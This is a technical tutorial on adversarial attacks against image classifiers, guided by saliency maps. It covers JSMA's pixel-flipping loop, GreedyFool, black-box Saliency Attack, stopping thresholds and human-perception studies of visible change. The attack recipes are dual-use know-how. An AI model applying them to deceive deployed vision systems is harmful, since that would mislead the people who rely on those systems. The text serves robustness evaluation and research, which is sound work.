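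distance ≈ smallest value, over all j ≠ c, of (z_c − z_j) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_j‖₂

The nearest class isn't always the runner-up. If the runner-up's score trails by 3 and the gradient of the score difference has length 2, the runner-up is 3/2 = 1.5 away. A class that trails by 5 but has a difference gradient of length 5 is only 5/5 = 1.0 away.

Finding the nearest class takes one gradient per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) derive the same difference of gradients but use only the true class's map to save computation. This shortcut is exact for a two-class network with a single score, because raising one class's score lowers the other's by the same amount. For more classes, they justify it as an average over possible rivals. They tested it on small networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by moving every pixel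 by 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 against the sign of the true class's gradient. Accuracy fell for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so the shortcut works as an attack, but the drop doesn't show how much smaller the changes could have been with the exact difference.

### Guided backpropagation

The plain gradient often looks like noise, and several methods alter the calculation to get a cleaner picture. A network computes gradients backwards, from the logit to the pixels. Let a be the input to a ReLU, and R the signal that arrives from the layer above, which is the rate at which the logit changes with the ReLU's output. Three rules for what to pass down to the layer below are:

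- Plain gradient: pass R if a > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- Guided backpropagation: pass R if a > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's variant: pass 1 if a > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here is what they do at four different ReLUs.

| Input a | Signal R | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Hendrycks and Gimpel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
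| 1 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which parts of an image activate a chosen unit. It gives sharper pictures, but they note that it does not compute a true gradient. Hendrycks and Gimpel's rule also discards the size of the signal, so a ReLU with almost no influence on the logit counts as much as one with fifty times the influence. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a much better map and used it to suggest, for example, that a network had labelled a desert scene a lakeside because lightning resembled the crest of a wave. They judged the maps by eye and didn't test how well the maps guide an attack.

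Guided backpropagation may guide the perturbation poorly because it removes the signal of −4 in the third row of the table. That signal means that raising this ReLU's output by 0.1 would lower the logit by 0.4, a larger change than the same increase would cause at any other ReLU in the table. An attacker who wants to lower the predicted class's logit would therefore use this ReLU first.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found a more basic problem by studying convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They proved that for a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the map is for. Such a network has learned nothing, so the clear picture can't explain its decisions. In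 a trained network, the filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, and leave a cleaner version of the image.

Nie and colleagues then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and computed saliency maps for two randomly chosen classes on each one. The two maps differed far more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda until the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map greatly but left the guided map almost the same.

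A map that hardly depends on the class seriously handicaps an attacker. The guided maps for cat and dog are nearly identical everywhere, so comparing them gives little idea of how to get from one class to the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel's variant also drops negative signals and may have the same weakness. The plain gradient is noisy but safer for guiding changes, even if the guided map makes a better illustration. The panda example is another reason to recompute the map, since the plain gradient of the original photograph described the altered one poorly.

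### The adversarial saliency map

Papernot and colleagues designed a map specifically for attacks. It scores each pixel by how much brightening it would help a chosen target class t at the expense of all the others. For pixel i, write

αᵢ = ∂z_t/∂xᵢ and βᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂xᵢ

so that αᵢ is the effect on the target and βᵢ the combined effect on the other classes. The score is

Sᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and Sᵢ = αᵢ · |βᵢ| otherwise

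The condition on αᵢ excludes pixels that would lower the target's logit when brightened. The condition on βᵢ excludes pixels that would raise the sum of the other logits. Without the condition on βᵢ, a pixel with α = 5 and β = 6 would score 30, although brightening it would raise that sum more than the target's logit. For darkening pixels, the map reverses both sign conditions.

The condition on βᵢ is necessary only because the map uses logits, which can all rise together. If the map used probabilities, raising the target class's probability would always lower the total of the others.

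Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and fails because it slightly raises the other classes' outputs. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, and fails because it slightly lowers the target's output. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. Searching every pair is manageable for a 28 × 28 image, which has about 307,000, but a 224 × 224 photograph has about 1.3 billion, so an evaluator would need to restrict the search or go back to single pixels.

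The map can also rank the wrong pixel highest because it adds up the effects on all the other classes. Suppose the classifier labels an image as a cat, the target is dog, and the only other class is fox. Brightening pixel A raises dog by 1, leaves cat unchanged and lowers fox by 4, for a score of 4. Brightening pixel B raises dog by 1, lowers cat by 2 and leaves fox unchanged, for a score of 2. The map ranks A higher, but B closes the gap between dog and cat three times as fast. With a thousand classes, most of β may come from classes the classifier was never likely to choose. Using the gradient of the dog logit minus the cat logit avoids this problem, although the evaluator then has to check that no third class overtakes both.

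A long enough targeted attack also risks drawing the target digit itself, in which case a person might agree with the new label. When Papernot and colleagues started from a blank image and brightened pixels according to their map, the results for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits. This confirms that the map finds pixels relevant to the target class. An untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest class, so it should usually need less change.

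### Pixels or regions

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative to pixel-level maps, highlights regions of the image. Mangla and colleagues describe this family of methods as combining the outputs of a convolutional layer, weighted using gradients. Each output is a grid that records where a pattern occurs in the image, and it is usually much coarser than the image. If the grid is 7 × 7 and the photograph is 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

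Region maps are less noisy than pixel maps and lead to compact changes, which may suit an evaluator who wants to imitate a sticker or a smudge. But they can't separate the few influential pixels in a block from the thousand or so others, so changing whole blocks is likely to alter more of the image than necessary. They also don't show whether to brighten or darken a pixel. Neither do the pixel maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which keep only the largest absolute gradient across the color channels. If the gradient of the predicted class at one pixel is 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows 0.9, but the attacker needs to know that adding green lowers the score. One solution is to choose the region with Grad-CAM and use the signed gradient inside it.

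### Robust classifiers and clearer maps

The quality of a map also depends on the classifier. People can recognise the object in the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks. To explain this, Etmann and colleagues measured how closely a map g matches its image x by the alignment, |⟨x, g⟩| / ‖g‖₂, where ⟨x, g⟩ is the sum of the products of each pixel and its entry in the map. For a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, the alignment equals the L2 distance to the boundary, so greater robustness means a closer match. A constant term breaks the equality, so in the four-pixel example the alignment is 4.5/√12, or 1.30, while the distance is 0.866.

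To see how far this holds for deep networks, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings, varying the robustness with a penalty on large gradients. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. As the median distance to the boundary increased, the median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images within a network, alignment and distance correlated strongly on MNIST but not visibly on ImageNet, so a clear map of one photograph is not evidence that the photograph is hard to attack.

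Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how close to linear the networks are. On ImageNet, the weighted sum of pixels typically grew from about 40% of the size of the lead to almost 100% as the networks became more robust. On MNIST, it began close to 100% and fell below 50% in the most robust networks. This could affect comparisons between classifiers. If a robust ImageNet network is closer to linear, its saliency map may be a better guide, and the attack may come closer to the smallest possible change. On a fragile network, the same attack could make more unnecessary changes, which would make the network look more robust than it is.

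Later researchers tried to use the link in training. Mangla and colleagues replaced adversarial perturbations with ones derived from saliency maps, and reported better robustness on four image datasets. Even the object outlines or boxes that some datasets provide helped, though finer maps helped more. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarises evidence that robust networks tend to have gradients that match what people see, and that training networks to have such gradients improves robustness.

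Clearer maps don't necessarily identify influential pixels better. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand a network's decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. They also removed the highest-ranked pixels and scored how far accuracy fell, with a higher score for a better map. Adversarial training raised this score only from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on a set of clothing images. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different networks, but people's ratings improved far more than the ranking of pixels did. Adversarial training also made the maps steadier when the images contained noise, but *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust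 and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region.

Etmann and colleagues left open whether the choice of norm matters. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, answer the related question of why the maps become sparse, with most entries close to zero. They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a close relative of adversarial training in L∞ favours accurate classifiers whose gradients have a small L1 norm. The proof applies in the limit of ever more data, ever wider networks and ever smaller budgets. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger L∞ budgets also gave sparser maps. Adversarial training in L2 did not increase sparsity.

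The four-pixel example shows why L∞ has this effect. If the weights change from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (3.46, 0, 0, 0), which have the same L2 length, and the lead stays at 3, the distance to the boundary is still 0.866 in L2 but rises from 0.5 to 0.866 in L∞. L∞ training therefore favors the change. But an attacker who alters only the first pixel now needs to change it by 0.866 instead of 1.0. Real training also shrinks the whole gradient, which makes every attack harder, so a saliency-guided attack could end up easier or harder. Still, concentrating influence in a few pixels may help explain why the L∞-trained classifier in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues did much worse in L0 than in L∞.

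## Changing salient pixels until the prediction flips

A saliency map ranks the pixels, but an evaluator still has to decide how far to change each one, how often to recompute the map, and when to stop. JSMA, introduced in 2015, specifies all three in a simple loop, and many later attacks keep the loop but replace part of it.

### JSMA step by step

Papernot and colleagues worked with 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network. The attacker chooses a target digit and a cap on the share of pixels they may change. All 784 pixels start as candidates, and each round goes as follows.

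1. Compute the derivative of every class's score with respect to every pixel, at the current image.
2. Score each pair of candidate pixels with the adversarial saliency map, using the pair's combined effects on the target class, α, and on all the other classes, β.
3. Turn both pixels of the highest-scoring pair fully white.
4. Remove those two pixels from the candidates.
5. Run the classifier on the altered image. Stop if the target class has won, if the number of changed pixels has reached the cap, or if no candidates remain. Otherwise, begin another round.

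The pair of pixels discussed earlier, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, scores 26.55. A pair with α = 6 and β = −4 would raise the target's score more but scores only 24, so JSMA would whiten the first pair and compute new derivatives before selecting another.

The loop never reverses a change, so a pixel that turns white in round 2 is still white in round 15, even if later changes have made it unnecessary. The score also doesn't account for how much brighter a pixel can get, so a nearly white pixel scores as highly as a black one with the same derivatives.

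### Results on digits, and why they did not settle the matter

Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 digits and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They capped the change at 14.5% of the pixels, which allowed them to change up to 112 pixels over 56 rounds. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784, and each took less than a second. Raising the cap hardly improved the success rate, and people in a separate study could still read most of the altered digits.

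Darkening pixels worked less well. In 9,000 attempts it succeeded 64.7% of the time, with an average change of 3.62%. That average covers only the successes and so leaves out many of the harder cases, which means the lower figure doesn't make darkening more efficient. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. Darkening may also work less well because most of a digit image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken.

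The attack's success rate and the average change to the image both depend on the classifier. When Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 altered digits to the training data and attacked the retrained network, the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average change rose by 37.5%.

They saw no reason why the method should fail on larger networks, but the digits were an unusually easy case. Because the background is black, almost every pixel can be changed across its full range, and each pixel is a single number, so there is only one way to brighten it. A pixel in a colour photograph has three numbers, and pushing each to an extreme gives eight possible colours. Scoring pairs is also very slow on large images. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels, but left JSMA out of the ImageNet tests for this reason.

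On the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, where they could include JSMA, it needed a median of 13 changed pixels to cause an error, while their own attack needed 4. JSMA's count was therefore a loose upper bound on the number of pixels needed, about three times what a better search could achieve. The percentage of pixels needed doesn't carry over to other image sizes either. On ImageNet, GreedyFool needed a median of 27 pixels, more than it needed on CIFAR-10 but only 0.03% of a 299 × 299 photograph.

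### Fewer pixels or fainter changes

GreedyFool has two stages. In the first, it repeatedly computes the gradient of the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, adds the pixels with the largest gradients to its selection, and adjusts every selected pixel, including those from earlier rounds. Once the label changes, the second stage restores selected pixels to their original values, starting with the least changed, and keeps each restoration if the image still fools the network. Unlike JSMA, GreedyFool can therefore undo its earlier choices.

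The first stage also takes account of visibility. Dong and colleagues trained a network to produce a distortion map, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, higher where a change would be easier to see. The network adds random noise to a photograph, with less noise where the map's values are high, and learns to place it so that a second network can't distinguish the noisy photograph from a clean one. GreedyFool excludes the 30% of pixels with the highest values and gives full weight to the 25% with the lowest. Between these two cut-offs, the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0. If the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.6, a pixel with a value of 0.5 has a weight of (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25. With a gradient of 4, it scores 4 × 0.25 = 1, so it ranks below a pixel with a gradient of 2 and full weight in a busy patch where changes hardly show.

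With each change limited to 10/255, the distortion map raised the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5. But the accuracy of a neural network trained to separate altered photographs from clean ones fell from 75.35% to 67.90%, where guessing would give 50%. The same trade-off appears when the limit varies.

| Largest change per pixel | Median pixels changed | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
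| 255/255 | 27 | 94.02% |
| 10/255 | 222.5 | 67.90% |
| 5/255 | 472 | 59.78% |
| 2.5/255 | 1,121 | 50.00% |

The top row is the smallest change by JSMA's measure, the share of pixels altered, but it was the easiest for the detector to identify. Dong and colleagues did not test human viewers, so the table covers only machine detection. It is still a strong reason not to use the pixel count to measure visible change.

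Full-intensity changes are often unnecessary. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took three attacks that limit the total change to an image and added a cap on the change to any single value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary classifier, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. The largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the attacks spread their changes over nearly three times as many values. The cap has to apply throughout the search, because clipping a finished perturbation removes change that the attack can't then make up elsewhere. Clipping afterward lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. Results were less consistent for adversarially trained classifiers, so no single cap suits every comparison. Shirian and colleagues did not use saliency to place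 the changes, but an evaluator could add the same cap to a saliency-guided attack. They also describe SAIF, an attack from 2025 that learns the location and size of changes together, with separate limits on each.

### Keeping the changes inside a region

A map can also be used to select a region, with another method choosing the pixels within it. *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* (2020) selects the region with a class activation map, a relative of Grad-CAM. Superpixels are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and changing each patch as a unit should produce fewer isolated specks but alter more of the image. *CAMERAS* (2021), a paper on sharper saliency maps, illustrates the regional approach with projected gradient descent at an L∞ budget of 12/255. Confining the changes to important regions made them much harder to see, while the attack fooled the network just as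 often and left it just as confident in the wrong label.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that a sharp boundary between altered and unaltered areas can make a perturbation more obvious. It therefore replaces the hard mask with a learned map of graded importance.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, tested the regional approach on a larger scale. Their attack is black-box: it uses the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. Because it can't compute the classifier's saliency map without gradients, it uses a separate network that finds prominent objects in photographs. The attack divides the picture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, keeps the parts that overlap the object, and tries raising or lowering each block by 0.05. It splits the most effective block into smaller ones, tries reversing the change in each, and continues down to single pixels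 as long as this helps. Then it moves to the next-best block.

They attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and scored how visible the changes were using most apparent distortion (MAD), a computed measure of image quality. They treated changes that scored 30 or less as practically imperceptible. The table gives the results with up to 10,000 queries per photograph.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled it with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed |
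|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% |
| Square Attack, object only | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% |

Limiting Square Attack to the object helped, but most of the improvement came from the search for smaller blocks. In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, the search fooled the classifier at MAD 30 or less on 86.2% of them when it stayed on the object, 79.6% when it covered the whole picture, and 57.0% when it had to stay off the object. A simpler greedy search on the object reached only 50.7%. Dai and colleagues also found that the searches with and without the object mask usually ended in almost the same place. A search that tests the real effect of each change can apparently find the influential region without the mask, which mainly saves queries. *PISA* (2022), another black-box attack, saves more queries by considering only one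 of every two neighbouring pixels in the salient region.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, put the larger changes in the background rather than the salient foreground. They argue that an attacker needs to avoid suspicion, and that people rarely suspect what they don't look at. Their dual-perturbation attack uses a model of human eye movements to separate foreground from background, and gives each its own perturbation budget. It also tries to keep the predicted gaze on the foreground, since heavy noise could draw attention to the background. With an L2 budget of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background, the attack reduced an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier's accuracy to below 10%.

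The classifier had trained against perturbations of size 2, so a background budget ten times as large was bound to hurt it. The test set also had only 100 photographs. The eye-movement model predicted that gaze would mostly stay on the foreground, but Tong and colleagues did not ask viewers what they noticed. The background changes can be plainly visible to anyone who looks there, so an evaluator measuring how much of a picture has visibly changed should count them in full. The dual-perturbation attack is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know whether a busy reviewer would object.

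### Testing each change before keeping it

JSMA moves a pixel through its full range on the strength of a derivative, which describes only very small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), published in November, gives a bound on the error. Let g be the gradient of the true class's lead at one pixel, v the change to that pixel, and C the number of colour channels. If λ limits how fast the gradient can vary as the pixel changes, then

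|actual change in the lead − g·v| ≤ λC/2

For a colour pixel, C is 3, so a predicted drop of 0.08 in the lead guarantees a real drop only if λ is below about 0.053.

To test the predictions, the researchers paused a pixel-by-pixel attack partway through, tried every possible next pixel, and compared the actual change in the lead with the predicted change. On nine defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. On five ImageNet classifiers, it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which is no better than chance. For two robust ImageNet networks, changing the top 0.1% of pixels was predicted to lower the lead by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the lead by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the steepest gradients were also the ones where the gradient changed fastest.

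On three robust convolutional networks for ImageNet, swaps that followed the gradient improved the attack less often than random swaps did. Saliency maps therefore do not seem to guide an attack better on robust networks when it makes full-range changes to single pixels. Etmann and colleagues' finding that robust ImageNet networks behave more like linear classifiers might have suggested that they would.

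The remedy is to run the classifier after each change and keep the change only if the lead has fallen. This can greatly reduce the number of steps needed when the gradient is useless. Suppose 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels are helpful. An attack can change 20 pixels, and to succeed it must include ten of the helpful ones. If it moves blindly and accepts every step, it will succeed at most about once in 70 million steps. If it swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help, it needs about 300 steps.

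Gradient-guided Random Search, the paper's proposed attack, combines this test with the gradient. It keeps the number of changed pixels fixed and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It draws the new pixels at random, with a mild preference for those with large gradients, and uses the sign of the gradient to set each colour channel to 0 or 1. It follows the gradient more closely when choosing which pixels to drop, because the gradient predicts the effect of removing a pixel much better than the effect of adding one. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation was between 0.63 and 0.65 for removals and between 0.06 and 0.12 for additions.

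The usual standard for attacks that change a few pixels is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines a random search with two versions of sparse projected gradient descent. *SegPAR* (2026) explains that the gradient descent versions optimise the location and size of the changes separately. In 17 of 18 tests, Gradient-guided Random Search was stronger than this ensemble or within one percentage point of it, using less than half the maximum computation. Accepting every swap without testing it made the attack fail on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images, a larger effect than that of any other design choice.

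An evaluator measuring visible change should use the map to choose candidate pixels and the classifier's actual output to decide which changes to keep. Without this test, an evaluator who changes pixels in a fixed order may add many that do nothing or even help the original class. Those pixels would still count as visible change and make the classifier look more robust than it is. Shirian and Vadaei also compute their map only once, from the unaltered image, but they use it to allocate a budget rather than to fix an order. Gradient-guided Random Search doesn't replace the whole procedure, because it has no term for visibility and only tests whether a given number of pixels is enough. Finding the smallest number requires repeating the attack with different budgets.

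### When to stop

JSMA stops as soon as the target class has the highest score, whatever its confidence. With ten classes, that confidence can be just above 10%. Requiring a more confident flip means changing more pixels, and these extra pixels can make up most of the measured change.

GreedyFool can keep changing pixels until another class's logit exceeds the original class's by a chosen margin. Dong and colleagues tried several margins on DenseNet-161, an ImageNet network, using only the first stage of the attack and allowing full-range changes. They also tested whether the altered photographs fooled VGG16, which the attack had not used.

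| Required lead | Same lead as a two-class confidence | Median pixels changed | Also fooled VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 23.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 53.5 | 29.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 75 | 40.0% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 97 | 48.0% |

Each extra logit required about 11 more pixels, so the strictest rule tripled the apparent robustness of the same network on the same kind of test. The last column supports requiring confident flips. A photograph that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may depend on a quirk of that boundary, while one that goes well past it is more likely to fool other networks too.

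A lead over the original class doesn't guarantee high confidence in the new one. If the new class has a logit of 6, the original has 0 and a third class has 5.9, the new class leads the original by 6 but has a confidence of only 52%. A rule for confident flips should therefore use the confidence itself or the lead over all other classes.

The classifier's starting confidence also affects how much change is needed to flip its prediction. Papernot and colleagues tracked class probabilities during their attacks and found that the hardest pairs of digits needed more change to leave the original class. From there, reaching the target took about the same amount of change for every pair. They linked this to the network's higher confidence on some digits. Requiring a minimum starting confidence removes borderline images, but large differences remain among the rest. In a two-class model, the predicted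 class's logit is 2.9 higher than the other at 95% confidence and 9.2 higher at 99.99%. To reach 90% confidence in the other class, the difference between the logits must change by 5.1 for the first image and 11.4 for the second.

Whether the flip must reach a chosen class or can reach any wrong class has an even larger effect. With 200 changed pixels, GreedyFool gave 94.6% of ImageNet photographs some wrong label, but it reached a chosen class for only 15.5%. With 1,000 pixels, the targeted figure rose to 84.9%. For a general measure of how easily a classifier is fooled, it is natural to accept any wrong class, since that requires the least change. On ImageNet, however, many of these flips may be between similar breeds of dog. If such confusions are harmless in the intended use, the evaluator can group the breeds and require a flip to a different group.

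### Why a threshold of 0.9 means different things

In a two-class model, the predicted class has confidence τ when its logit exceeds the other by ln(τ/(1 − τ)). At τ = 0.9, this gap is ln 9, or 2.20. Halving all the logits changes no decision, but reaching 0.9 then requires a gap of 4.39 in the original logits, which would have given a confidence of 98.8% before the halving.

Suppose an image starts with a logit lead of 3.2 in the original model, and changing each salient pixel lowers it by 0.5. Seven pixels flip the prediction whether or not the logits are halved. Reaching a confidence of 0.9 in the other class takes 11 pixels in the original model and 16 in the halved one. The halved model therefore seems about 45% more robust, although it would misclassify exactly the same images. Halving might also exclude the image from the test, because it lowers the starting confidence from 96% to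 83%, which is below a starting threshold of 0.9. A threshold on the gap between logits, like GreedyFool's, has the same weakness, because dividing the logits shrinks the gap too.

The logit lead needed to reach 0.9 confidence also depends on the number of classes. If all the other classes have equal logits, the required lead over each is 4.39 with ten classes and 9.10 with a thousand. In practice, a few of the other classes usually receive most of the remaining confidence, so the required lead varies from image to image.

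Like rescaling, an attack can change a model's confidence without changing its decision. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture by at most 8/255 and required the answer to stay exactly the same. Before the attack, a typical confidence score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one between 72% and 83% of the time. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, this fell to 9% or less. They note that earlier work had changed the confidence of image classifiers without changing their predictions. Some of the pixels that an attack changes after the label has flipped may therefore do little except raise the reported confidence.

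### What to hold fixed

The safest approach is to measure the visible change in each image twice, once when the prediction first flips and again when it reaches the confidence threshold. The first measurement doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, as long as the attack's choice of pixels doesn't either. The gap between the two measurements shows how much of the score comes from requiring confidence.

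If the confident flip is the main result, the evaluator should put the classifiers on a common scale before attacking them. One way is to divide each classifier's logits by a constant, chosen so that its average confidence on a separate set of unaltered images equals its accuracy on them. This completely removes the problem in the example, because if the original model needs a constant of 1.4, the halved one needs 0.7, and both then give identical confidences. For classifiers that differ in more than scale, the match holds only on average and only for unaltered images, since no altered images were used to choose the constants.

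All the classifiers should be tested on the same photographs, chosen from those that all of them label correctly and with enough confidence on the common scale. Otherwise, a strict starting threshold could give one classifier an easier set than another. The attacks should also use the same rule for target classes, limit on each pixel's change, number of pixels added per round, schedule for recomputing the map, and cap on the total number of pixels changed. An attack that adds 100 pixels at a time may overshoot the flip by as many as 99. Restoring unnecessary pixels afterwards, as GreedyFool does, reduces this error, but after each restoration the image must still get the new label and meet the confidence threshold.

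The last check is to save the altered image as an ordinary file, load it again and confirm the flip. Such a file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving rounds them. Dong and colleagues found that this rounding erased some of the faintest changes made by Carlini and Wagner's attack. If a flip depends on changes too small to store, it would not survive in any picture a person could be shown.

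## Measuring how visible the change is

After an altered image makes the classifier confidently change its label, the evaluator needs to know how different that image looks from the original. Perceptual metrics such as SSIM and LPIPS only estimate how different the two images would look to people, so researchers have to check them against human judgments.

### When people begin to notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer reports seeing. They used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each was 299 × 299 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, or 268,203 values in total. Participants started from the original photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time. Each step was 1/255 of the range from black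 to full brightness. Participants could also step back as far as the original, and they submitted the picture when it first looked different.

Each photograph appeared with ten patterns of change. In eight, every selected value moved by the same amount, up if it started below 128 and down otherwise, so that no value could leave the valid range before step 128. These eight patterns differed in how many values they changed (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203), whether they changed only red or all three colours, and where the changes fell (in a central rectangle, at scattered points, or around the animal's eyes). The other two patterns came from attacks on Inception-v3, one using a single gradient step and the other using projected gradient descent.

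Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online, who took 33 minutes on average to finish the study. Besides the 30 real trials, each person did four attention checks, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of step 20 on all four checks.

The design makes it possible to test all norms together. If s values each change by an amount a, the p-norm of the perturbation is

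‖δ‖_p = a · s^(1/p)

For any p, two patterns with the same s therefore have the same norm only if they have the same a. If any norm matched human perception, people would begin to notice both patterns at the same strength.

The cat photograph shows that the norm of a change doesn't reliably measure how visible it is. People noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median strength of 37, but when the 288 values were at random places, the median was 62. If location made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. Both changes are only just noticeable at those strengths, yet the scattered one is 68% larger in every norm from L1 to L∞. L0 fails for another reason, which is that it equals 288 for both patterns at any strength, including strengths at which nobody saw anything.

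The panda photograph produced two more mismatches. People noticed a change to the red values of 288 scattered pixels at a median strength of 57.5. They noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels at 31, even though this also changes 288 values. They also noticed a change to a central square at a median strength of 6, but did not notice a change to the whole picture until 9.5. The square may have been easier to see because its edge stood out against the black and white animal.

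Since no norm fitted, Sen and colleagues looked for the closest. A perfect measure would give the same value to every just noticeable version of a photograph, so they compared how widely each norm's values spread. They first scaled each norm by the distance it gives between the photograph and a black image. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, had the smallest spread. It gives large changes more weight than L2 does, and unlike L∞ it still grows with the number of values changed. It is still a poor measure because, like the other norms, it gives the cat's scattered change a value 68% larger than that of the equally noticeable change around the eyes.

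The experiment used only three photographs, and the participants knew a change was coming and could return to the original at any time. It still gives strong evidence against the idea that one norm fits all images, because a single clear exception is enough to refute that idea.

### Why pixel count understates the visibility of guided changes

If a classifier recognises a cat by its eyes, a saliency-guided attack will change pixels around them, where people notice changes at 60% of the strength needed elsewhere. The attack may therefore be easier to see than a random one, even if it needs to change fewer pixels.

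The 3-norm gives a rough idea of how many fewer pixels the guided attack would have to change to make up for this. If noticeability depends on a · s^(1/3), then making a change 1.68 times as strong has the same effect as changing 1.68³, or about 4.7, times as many values. At equal strength, changing about 61 values around the eyes would be as noticeable as changing 288 at random places. A guided attack that only halved the number of changed values would therefore have an L0 score twice as good as the random attack's but be easier to spot. The factor of 4.7 comes from one photograph and a norm that fits badly, so it should not be used as a correction, but it does show that an attack can change modestly fewer pixels and still be more visible.

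Saliency guidance can also make changes harder to notice. If a classifier relies on the grass behind a cow, guidance puts the changes in a busy background, where people may overlook them. To see which case applies, an evaluator can compare the saliency map with a human importance map, such as those that players of the online game ClickMe produced. The evaluator can also test visibility directly with the arrow-key procedure, replaying the attack from the original image one change at a time and asking participants to stop at the first visible difference. This shows whether people notice before or after the classifier's prediction flips.

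### Noticing a change and misrecognising the object

Papernot and colleagues tested how people see digits altered by JSMA, using 349 participants on an online work platform. The participants saw each digit alone, without its original, and answered whether it was a digit and, if so, which one. They labelled 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They were right about 90% of the time when JSMA had changed fewer than 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), and 71% of the time when it had changed more. The average successful attack changed only 32 pixels, so most successful attacks left the digit easy to read.

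People identified altered digits about as accurately as unaltered ones when each altered pixel moved by no more than 70% of its range. At the full range, their accuracy fell to about 90%. But with weaker changes, the attack had to alter more pixels.

These results show that people can still read a digit that has specks around it. They don't support Papernot and colleagues' summary that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", because nobody asked the participants whether they saw anything odd. Thirty-two white specks on a black background are very easy to see.

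A change can also go unnoticed even though it alters the label a person gives the image. When a clean bar turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, as in the earlier example, a person who sees only the altered picture labels it a 7 and notices nothing strange. The same person would notice the bar immediately if the original were beside it.

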